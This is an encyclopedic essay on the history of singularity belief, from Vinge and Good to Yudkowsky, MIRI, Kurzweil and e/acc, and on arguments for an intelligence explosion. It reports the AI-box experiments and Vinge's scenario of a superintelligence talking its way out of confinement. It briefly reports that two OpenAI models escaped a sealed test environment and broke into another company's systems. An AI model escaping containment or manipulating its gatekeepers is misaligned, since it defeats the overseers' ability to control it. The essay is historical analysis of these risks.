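# Belief in the technological singularity: the community that expects AI to surpass humanity, and either merge with it or end it

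## What is the technological singularity, and what does it mean to believe in it?

The technological singularity is the expected point at which artificial intelligence passes human ability and further change becomes too fast or too strange for humans to predict. The idea came from mathematicians and science-fiction writers, and a community has formed around it since the early 1990s. Some members hope people will merge with the machines, others fear the machines will kill everyone, and a few would be content to see humanity replaced. For most of that time mainly enthusiasts used the word, but the heads of the largest AI companies now apply it to the present. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has placed humanity in its "foothills", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the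 next era of human history is here* (2026).

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Believers usually expect AGI first and superintelligence later, and they often argue about how long the gap between them will be.

### The history of the word

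In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is no longer well behaved. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where, in Stephen Hawking's words, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, "our ability to predict the future would break down". The metaphor of a technological singularity takes the steeply rising curve from mathematics and the failure of prediction from physics.

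The first known use of "singularity" about human history is a single sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote soon after the death of his friend von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, gave no date for the conversation and did not say which of them chose the word, though people often quote the sentence as von Neumann's prophecy. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the memoir's first draft as "written in haste". The sentence is about accelerating progress and does not mention thinking machines. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces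 the theme of acceleration to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general law of accelerating progress.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the singularity to intelligent machines. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put the idea into print in the magazine Omni in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage, in which Vinge predicts that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a turning point as impenetrable to us as "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He was worried partly as a writer, because he thought an intelligible story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between.

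In a 2001 interview quoted in the same entry, Vinge said that von Neumann had in mind technical progress so advanced that the result would be unknowable, whereas he himself saw the fundamental cause as technology creating something smarter than human. Many new inventions would therefore be evidence for von Neumann's version but not for Vinge's, which only a mind better than ours would support.

### Vinge's 1993 essay

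Vinge gave the idea its lasting form at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He listed four ways such intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network and its users might "wake up" as one entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the person counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

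From the start, there were two broad routes to the singularity: machines that surpass humans, and humans amplified by machines. Vinge called the second route Intelligence Amplification and suspected it was much easier. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, so improving on a person ought to take less work than figuring out what a mind is and then building one. He suggested projects ranging from chess tournaments for human-computer teams to electrodes implanted in an animal's developing brain. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might lead to the singularity before anything else.

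Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but admitted that he could not show it. A reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that an amplified human would carry instincts shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, while a machine built from scratch might be kinder.

Vinge was pessimistic about controlling such a machine. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed constraining superhuman devices with physical barriers or built-in rules and using only their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. He thought rules would also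 fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would produce a weaker machine, and competitors would build machines without them. He considered speed the lesser problem. He called a fast but human-like mind "weakly superhuman" and doubted that a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight, however fast it ran. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different quality of mind, which he could describe mostly by analogy with the rise of humans among the animals.

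The essay's weakest claim is that the singularity is inevitable. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government on Earth feared it, because a ban ensures that someone else gets there first. Fisher and Severini note that this is a claim about human society, not technology. It holds if rivals cannot check on one another and enforce an agreement, and Vinge assumed they could not. He did acknowledge that the singularity might not be possible. If single neurons turned out to compute far more than most people assumed, he wrote, hardware progress might level off and no machine would ever wake up. In 2007 he gave a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

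Vinge thought the singularity might cause human extinction, but that this was perhaps not the most frightening possibility. He also pictured a world that kept human-level minds as components, much as humans now keep animals. The best outcome he could ask for was "that humans themselves would become their own successors", with gentle treatment for anyone who preferred to stay unaltered. Even this troubled him, because a mind that never grows cannot live forever without endlessly repeating itself, and one that grows enough may feel little kinship with the person it once was. The same essay contains both the hope of merging and the fear of extinction that later divided the community.

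### Three meanings

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, complained of "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) separated three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The accelerating-change school observes that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. For example, according to the community wiki on LessWrong, a website where many believers later gathered, the last 200 years brought more technological revolutions than the 20,000 before them. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so future inventions can be dated fairly precisely. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

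A second school, the event horizon, is Vinge's. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before, and its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. Vinge told Wired in 1995, in an interview archived by Elon University, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The chess example doesn't support a claim that strong, because a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict with some confidence that it will win.

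The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 as a runaway rise in ability once minds can improve minds. The mechanism is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Yudkowsky's example is humans with brain-computer interfaces, who would probably use their added intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fission in a critical mass of uranium. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out, whereas at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements.

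Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, describing the year 2099 by extending today's computing trends past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts the event horizon claim, which holds that such forecasts are impossible. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, which holds that progress would become much faster than the old trend.

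So a person can hold one of these views without the others. Vinge read von Neumann as expecting acceleration without superhuman minds. Believing in the horizon doesn't require believing in an explosion, since the first mind beyond ours could baffle us even if it never built a better one. Someone can also expect superhuman minds and still doubt the horizon. In 1998, the programmer Hal Finney discussed the popular analogy that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects on the Extropians email list, where early enthusiasts for radical technology debated Vinge's ideas. He questioned whether posthumans would be so far beyond our understanding.

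The term still has more than one meaning. When Altman announced that the singularity had arrived, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) explained it to ABC's audience as AI that can improve itself, while *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explained it to Fortune's readers as AI that surpasses humans. These are different events, and different evidence bears on them. Days before the podcast appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That is evidence about what the models can do and how well their makers contain them, but it is little evidence about whether AI is now improving AI. Altman also predicted that the outcome would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world", which *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity'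 with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) quotes in disputing the whole announcement. Under Vinge's strict definition, nobody can make that forecast.

### Four claims

Whichever meaning they prefer, most believers think that superhuman AI is possible, that it is near, that the transition to it will be fast, and that it will decide humanity's fate. Some people accept only some of these claims.

The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that thinking machines were impossible. Most technical people in Vinge's circle accepted that they were possible but disagreed about how soon they would arrive. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines where participants generally agreed that a mind does not have to be biological, but differed on how close computers were to the brain's raw power. Most expected computers to match it in ten to forty years. One minority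 thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand, while another suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Usage varies, and the *Lexicon of Terms*, a collection of transhumanist vocabulary, credits Yudkowsky with a definition of "hard takeoff" that allows only hours or weeks. Someone can consistently believe that AGI is close and that superintelligence will take another generation.

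Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. Those who expect AI to cause human extinction mostly do so because they think this work will fail. Merging means joining with AI, either through brain implants or by becoming software. Mind uploading, the more radical way to merge, means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. More (2001), in a glossary for fellow enthusiasts, listed its advantages as easier upgrades and a backup in case of accident.

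Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that superhuman AI is possible, 70% that it is near if it is possible, 50% that the takeoff is fast if it is near, and 70% that the effect is decisive if all the rest holds. The chance that all four claims are true is then about 22%, much lower than any of the separate estimates. But a slow takeoff could also decide humanity's fate, so the chance of a decisive outcome could be higher than 22%. Believers also differ in how firmly they hold these claims. Fisher and Severini contrast Vinge, who treated the transformation as inevitable, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it likely if technological trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

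Fisher and Severini go further and argue that the disagreement between believers and sceptics is mostly philosophical. They say it depends on whether intelligence can be non-biological, what time frame suits a prediction, and what shape technological change takes over the long run. These questions come before whether the result will be good or bad. Their argument is persuasive about whether a singularity is possible and about the long run. It is less persuasive about how soon one might happen, because what AI systems can and cannot do in a given year is surely evidence about that, and more of it keeps arriving.

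### From a forecast to a way of life

A person can agree with all four claims without changing much about how they live. Many people expect superhuman AI within their lifetimes and still save for retirement. For others, the expectation shapes everything else they think and plan. Outsiders had noticed this by 1994, when a writer in the magazine Science Fiction Eye joked about an "illness" whose sufferers talk excitedly of the singularity and find it pointless to work in "doomed" industries like microelectronics.

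The meaning of "Singularitarian" also shifted from belief to commitment. Mark Plus, a member of the Extropians, coined the word in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. According to a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, when Yudkowsky decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for "ownership of the word" and got it. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, then redefined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". He roughly rated helping when a chance comes along as 25% commitment, looking for chances as 50%, and planning and creating them as 80%.

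The new definition also required the singularity to be a natural event that people bring about through technology. Members with religious reasons for wanting it were supposed to keep those reasons out of the engineering. The singularity also had to be for everyone, so a person who hoped to be the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind was not a Singularitarian. Someone who expected it to exterminate humanity could still be one if they expected to die with everyone else.

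The word "singularitarian" later took on broader meanings. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used it for anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. Others use it for anyone who predicts a singularity.

To be a subculture, people who share a forecast also need words that outsiders do not know, places to meet, texts that members expect each other to have read, and norms about how to behave. The Extropians and the Singularitarians who came out of their circle had all of these by 2000. Max More's glossary includes "deathism" for the acceptance of death, "disasterbation" for idle fantasies about catastrophe, and "a hubris" as the collective noun for a group of Extropians. A reporter for The Observer (1995) described Extropian T-shirts, a special handshake, the greeting "Upward and Outward!" and adopted names (More was born Max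 O'Connor). Extropians met on an email list, and in April 1999 Yudkowsky's *LIST* announcement (1999) opened a separate one for Singularitarians, with every subscription subject to approval. Vinge's essay was the text they argued over. The *Principles* set out norms, including that another member's success in creating superhuman intelligence "counts as my success".

The label "Singularitarian" never caught on widely. A writer in Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) had the impression that few people were willing to use it for themselves. Fisher and Severini likewise describe a movement that fell out of fashion, but they add that its way of thinking went on to shape how many technical experts see the prospects for AGI, including experts who would never have used the label.

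## How did a community form around the idea?

### The Extropians

People who expected a singularity first gathered in significant numbers on an email list that the Extropy Institute, a Californian non-profit, ran from the early 1990s. The institute's leading thinker was Max More, who had moved from Oxford to Los Angeles in 1987 to study for a doctorate in philosophy. By then he had joined Alcor, which freezes the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In 1988 he and his friend Tom Bell started a magazine, *Extropy*, with the early subtitle "Vaccine for Future Shock", and they later founded the institute. More used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean a living system's order, intelligence, vitality and drive to improve.

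The singularity was one of many interests for the Extropians, who also wrote about life extension, space exploration, nanotechnology and markets for betting on ideas. Besides Hal Finney, the list's members included the economist Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom, then a philosophy student. Most hoped to live indefinitely and wanted governments to stay out of the way. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that his own movement "grew out of transhumanist anarchocapitalism, which grew out of libertarian science fiction". The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, when its board declared its mission "essentially completed". By then, the members who cared most about the singularity had long had their own places to discuss it.

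### "As fast as possible"

In November 1996, seventeen-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky told the Extropians about two web pages that he thought would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". In "Staring into the Singularity" he tried to convey how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be, and how pointless it was to discuss life after their arrival. In *Sites*, his message to the list, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the practical conclusion as an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

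Yudkowsky had found the idea in a library copy of a book by Vinge. When he read that history would pass beyond human understanding, he thought first that Vinge was right and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He told this story two years later in another message to the list. By then he was less confident of surviving. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he was still sure superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure "that this precludes taking us apart for spare atoms". He accepted that everyone might die, but said his dedication to the singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of the dark outcomes were anywhere from 0% to 90%.

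That follows from what he believed at the time, though it sounds mad. He thought that some generation would eventually have to choose between the singularity and extinction, so waiting would only pass the choice on. He also thought that whatever replaced humanity would be better than humanity, and would give meaning to all the generations before it. On those assumptions, even a 90% chance of death is tolerable. But if the successor might be neither wise nor good, humanity could die for nothing, and the case for hurrying fails. The case also depends on whether a delay could improve the odds, which the 1998 message does not address.

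The *Principles* of January 2000 turned this urgency into a plan. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's best chance of survival "lies in creating the Singularity as fast as possible". He argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. The superweapon he feared most was nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a "planetwide and very short war". He also argued that delay would leave people already living to die of old age. His four grandparents were all alive, and he wanted them to survive.

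He nevertheless opposed any attempt to ban or regulate nanotechnology, which he expected to cause the war. He thought a ban in the democracies would hand the technology to terrorists and rogue states, and that a public frightened of nanotechnology would soon demand controls on AI as well. His principle of Nonsuppression allowed believers to compete with a project they thought dangerous, or to win its members over, but not to stop it by force.

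The document is also openly utopian. Yudkowsky noted that 150,000 people die every day and wrote that he was working to permanently end death, poverty, cruelty and every other ugliness. He hoped every human being could keep growing forever. He thought that even if superintelligence exterminated humanity, dying "in the creation of something better" would be less pointless than dying of old age.

### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

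*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources Yudkowsky thought the project needed, and proposed an institution to pursue it. The email list SL4 began in February 2000. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had drawn up for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. Level four included superintelligence. Extropians had argued about whether to take the singularity seriously, but people on SL4 took that for granted and argued about how to build it.

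Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins), according to the wiki chronology *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Atkins and Stoeckel supplied the first money. Yudkowsky had already described how he thought donors and the people they fund should relate to each other, in a story about a donor, Alice, who gives a planner named Bob a million dollars. Bob owes Alice no gratitude, because she is using him to reach her own goal. Yudkowsky conceded that it remained to be seen how well this would work in practice.

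The institute began near Atlanta and intended to write an AI itself. In July 2001 it launched a project to create Flare, a programming language for that purpose, but cancelled it in 2003. The list's best-known experiment, the AI-box game, turned Vinge's scenario of a prisoner in a locked house into a contest. Yudkowsky played an AI sealed inside a computer, a volunteer played the gatekeeper who was supposed to keep it there, and the two communicated only by typed text.

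The gatekeeper let the AI out in March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret and later said he had lost two other games. The results show that a determined person can sometimes talk someone out of a firm resolution. They are weak evidence about machines because there were few players, both sides were human, and the gatekeepers came from a group that already took the danger seriously.

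### Yudkowsky changes his mind

The community's main change in thinking came between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky stopped believing that a superintelligence would automatically be good. He had concluded that a mind's goals are separate from its intelligence, so a brilliant machine might pursue something worthless to us. He therefore thought an AI would be dangerous unless its makers designed it to be "Friendly", his word for reliably acting for the benefit of humans.

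Yudkowsky started using the word "Friendly" some time before he came to fear AI. The first official purpose of the institute now called MIRI was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", yet MIRI describes its founding goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. These goals are consistent if its founders thought friendliness was a design task they would surely get right. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the design features that he thought would produce a benevolent machine. The institute released a first version of that work on 18 April 2001, and Yudkowsky revised the *Principles* the next day. In the revised text he recalls having been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", adds "(probably true)", and says that Friendly AI has made things "a bit more complicated". He may have written those lines that day, and he seems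 to have been partway through changing his mind.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realising what it would have done if anyone had managed to build it. Even after taking up Friendly AI, he wrote, he had not emotionally believed that it could fail, much as a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt doesn't really believe in car accidents. He now understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if his arguments were good and he followed the rules of science. He decided to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet."

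He gave several reasons for having taken so long. One was that he was raised to favor technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, another of his autobiographical essays, he recalls his father saying that present-day regulators would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. The same joke appears in the *Principles* as part of the case against suppressing any technology. According to the summaries in *Rationality Reading Group*, a guide to these essays, he was also so good at refuting other people's ideas that he assumed his own were correct. It was also embarrassing to admit, among people who wanted to build AGI, that he was not ready to write code.

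Yudkowsky wrote this account of himself about six years later, for readers he was teaching to admit mistakes. The first half is easy to check, because the messages of 1996 and 1998 survive and are as reckless as he says. The evidence for the moment of conversion is mostly his word, and even the date varies slightly. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby's list of the relevant essays, puts the final realisation in 2003. The change was also narrower than his dramatic account suggests. He still wanted a superintelligence and expected to help build it, but he was no longer in a hurry and no longer assumed that things would turn out well.

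Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought his new plan, to solve friendliness before building an AGI, was worse than the old one. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, argued in the comments under the 2008 essay that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving friendliness first would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful team would lose the race. Another reader replied that arriving first is worthless unless you know that your AI will be safe. Yudkowsky had once made the racing argument himself, but he had already answered it in the essay. He wrote, "I was not being graded on a curve," meaning that a team could be more careful than all its rivals and still get everyone killed.

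Both sides had a point. A cautious project protects nobody if a rival builds a dangerous machine first, but a project that rushes to finish first may build that machine itself. Legg worried about theorising without a design, and a ruder commenter compared Yudkowsky to someone who plans to think very hard about the Great American Novel and then write it. Legg's worry now looks well founded, since today's leading systems learn from vast amounts of data and look little like the AI that SL4 discussed.

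### The Singularity Summits and Singularity University

The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005 and soon found a much richer patron in Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal. Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000 in a fundraising drive that winter. He also helped pay for the first Singularity Summit, which the institute held with Stanford University in 2006. The San Francisco Chronicle described it as a "coming-out party" for transhumanism.

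On an email list, believers had mostly met other believers. The Summits put them in front of a general audience and critics. The speakers in 2006 included Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and More, as well as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted Kurzweil's forecasts, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who did not want the future that believers predicted. Kurzweil was the main attraction, and his book *The Singularity Is Near*, published the year before, had introduced far more people to the word "singularity" than SL4 ever did. The institute held a Summit every year until 2012.

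Kurzweil and the institute meant different things by the singularity. Kurzweil presented charts of exponential growth and an approximate date, and he expected people to merge with their machines. Yudkowsky had come to think that the outcome depended on how the first self-improving AI was built, and that it would be disastrous by default. For several years both men spoke about the singularity at the same events, and a newcomer could easily have thought they agreed.

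In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which opened the following year at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, with support from NASA and Google. The unaccredited school offered entrepreneurs and executives courses on fast-moving technologies, to prepare leaders for accelerating change. It taught the mildest version of the belief, which was also the easiest to sell to companies. Students could learn a good deal about exponential growth without forming any view about superintelligence.

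### LessWrong

Yudkowsky had meanwhile drawn a second lesson from his mistake, that people needed to reason better before they built anything, because a clever person could argue himself into building something that would kill everyone. He dated the start of his "training as a rationalist" to the moment he realised this. In April 2003 he told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent.

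In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing for the blog Overcoming Bias alongside Robin Hanson from the Extropians list. He wrote hundreds of essays on probability, evidence and the predictable errors of human judgement. Readers call them the Sequences, and they later became a book. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a site where anyone could post and members voted on what they read. The people who gathered around it became known as the rationalists.

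One reader guessed that Yudkowsky meant the blog to enhance human intelligence, which was Vinge's other route to the singularity. Yudkowsky denied a similar suggestion. But the site did bring people into the community, and it changed who joined. Extropians had usually arrived through science fiction, cryonics or libertarian politics. Someone could come to LessWrong to learn about cognitive biases and only later encounter the argument about AI. Many came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky published in instalments from 2010 to 2015. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong users said they had found the site through it.

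This gave the belief in superintelligence a larger and more argumentative public, one that prided itself on changing its mind. But the person who taught many members how to weigh evidence was also the person whose conclusions about AI they would then evaluate. Agreement among rationalists is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had reached it separately, though this doesn't make the conclusions wrong.

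### The institute drops the word

By 2012 the Singularity Institute had an audience and wanted researchers. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its director, Luke Muehlhauser, declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Singularity University bought the Summit, and as part of the deal the institute agreed to change its name to avoid being confused with the university. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had already taken over the teaching of rationality.

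On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The sale prompted the change, but the institute chose a bland name deliberately. MIRI (2013) told its supporters that researchers in its market research had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". Its mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

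Many members were glad that the institute dropped its old name. In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one wrote that "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers strange first impressions. On his personal website, Yudkowsky complains that the term has picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations", tells readers to forget it, and calls everything he produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete". His 2008 confession, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, originally described his momentum "into the Singularity", but a later edition has "into the intelligence explosion".

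The institute, which had worked out of four apartments in Berkeley in 2011, went on to attract new donors. By July 2022, according to an Effective Altruism Forum entry on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave several million dollars' worth of Ethereum in 2021. Open Philanthropy belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its members overlapped heavily with the rationalists, and many came to rank AI among the most important problems in the world. The institute appealed to such donors because it might help to prevent a catastrophe, and talk of godhood would not have won them over.

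### How one scene became several

The people who had shared an email list, and then a stage, now belong to camps that often can't stand one another.

Kurzweil's followers have changed the least. Kurzweil still expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, and expects people to connect their brains directly to it by 2045, making themselves a million times more intelligent. His followers have kept the exponential curves, the date, the hope of merging with AI and the label "Singularitarian". Kurzweil uses the label for himself, and Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* is a statement of belief by a writer who has it printed on a business card.

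The rationalists, and the AI safety researchers who came out of their circle, kept the belief in an intelligence explosion and the conviction that superintelligence will decide humanity's fate. They dropped the idea that exponential curves can predict when it will arrive, and they no longer expect a good outcome unless people do the work of aligning it. Most of them avoid the singularity label. AI safety has since grown well beyond this circle, and many of its researchers came from ordinary machine learning and never thought of themselves as believers.

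Fisher and Severini doubt that people who stop using the language of the singularity have also dropped its assumptions. They point out that Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and relied instead on surveys of experts. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, where believers were probably common. They make a similar point about Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who distances himself from Singularitarians but describes exponential technological growth as practically unstoppable.

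The criticism fits Suleyman better than it fits MIRI, which has abandoned one of the movement's oldest assumptions, that people can't stop the singularity. Vinge had written that if the singularity can happen, it will, and in 2000 Yudkowsky regarded suppressing a technology as both futile and wrong. MIRI began by trying to speed up superhuman AI, but it now says that alignment is not on track, that the default outcome is human extinction, and that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves the problem.

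Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, took up the earlier push for speed. It began online in 2022 around a few pseudonymous accounts, the best known of which, "Beff Jezos", belonged to the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Its members want AI developed as fast as possible and regard regulation as the real danger. The investor Marc Andreessen, who became its most prominent ally, dismissed those who warn of catastrophe as naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists. Much of this resembles the *Principles*, including the claims that delay leads to deaths and that controls on one technology spread to others. The resemblance doesn't prove that e/acc took its ideas from there, since both movements drew on an older libertarian enthusiasm for technology. Members mostly call themselves accelerationists, and many treat Yudkowsky, who made those arguments in 2000, as their chief opponent.

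The old word is most visible today on Reddit, where the forum r/singularity has millions of subscribers. Yudkowsky's 1999 list required approval to join, but anyone can join the forum, and members have no obligation to work for the cause. They share news about the latest models, argue about when AGI will arrive, and talk, sometimes jokingly, about their hopes for cures and fears for their jobs. Most are Singularitarians only in the loose original sense of people who think a singularity may be coming. As the forum grew, many sceptics and pessimists joined, and some of the enthusiasts left for r/accelerate, a smaller forum that bans people who argue for slowing AI down.

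## Why would AI pass human ability quickly?

Believers who hope for superintelligence and those who dread it mostly share one argument for a fast takeoff, which is recursive self-improvement. AI is a product of research, which is intellectual work, so an AI that became good enough at research could take over the job of improving AI. The argument leaves out how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find, which largely determines how fast the takeoff would be.

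### Good's argument

I. J. Good had the idea of an intelligence explosion some years before his famous paper. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could probably build one with the intelligence of a human baby for many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

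Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, assumed that people can build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than any person could. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

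The conclusion doesn't follow from those premises alone. They establish that one machine would design better than any person, but not how much better its successor would be, how long the work would take, or whether the successor could design a better machine in turn. Good also compared the machine with individual people, but thousands of people contribute to a modern computer. A machine could outdo each of them and still be slower than the whole industry. The usual answer is that whoever has one such machine can run many copies. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff was already discussing a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers in 1985.

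Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. Many writers leave out this condition, but Vinge quoted it.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into steps so that a sceptic would have to say which one was wrong. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades after AI+. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, resource shortages and decisions to stop.

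Chalmers argues that AI is possible because the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate, and because evolution has already produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Whether AI leads to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than any human, depends on how people make the first AI. Some methods can't be extended to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates intelligent beings, but getting better at sex doesn't give people more intelligent children, and simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. However, programmers can improve most software, and they can give a learning machine a better learning algorithm. Developers have kept extending machine learning, the method behind today's AI, so this step in the argument looks much more likely to hold now than it did in 2010.

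The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supports this step with what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

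Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right to the extent that the thesis rests on the Turing example.

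Chalmers saw the proportionality thesis as the crux, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* he expressed mild disappointment that none of the 26 published responses to his article had focused on it. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" would surpass all existing teachers, including at teaching people to teach, and would therefore train even better teachers, so there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. Believers therefore need a reason to think that AI design is different from teaching, where a pupil's brain can absorb only so much and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching.

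Chalmers's refined argument needs a self-reinforcing ability, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others we care about, such as doing science. It doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. The link matters for judging recent evidence because, without it, programming ability might grow explosively while the other abilities lagged behind.

### A simple model

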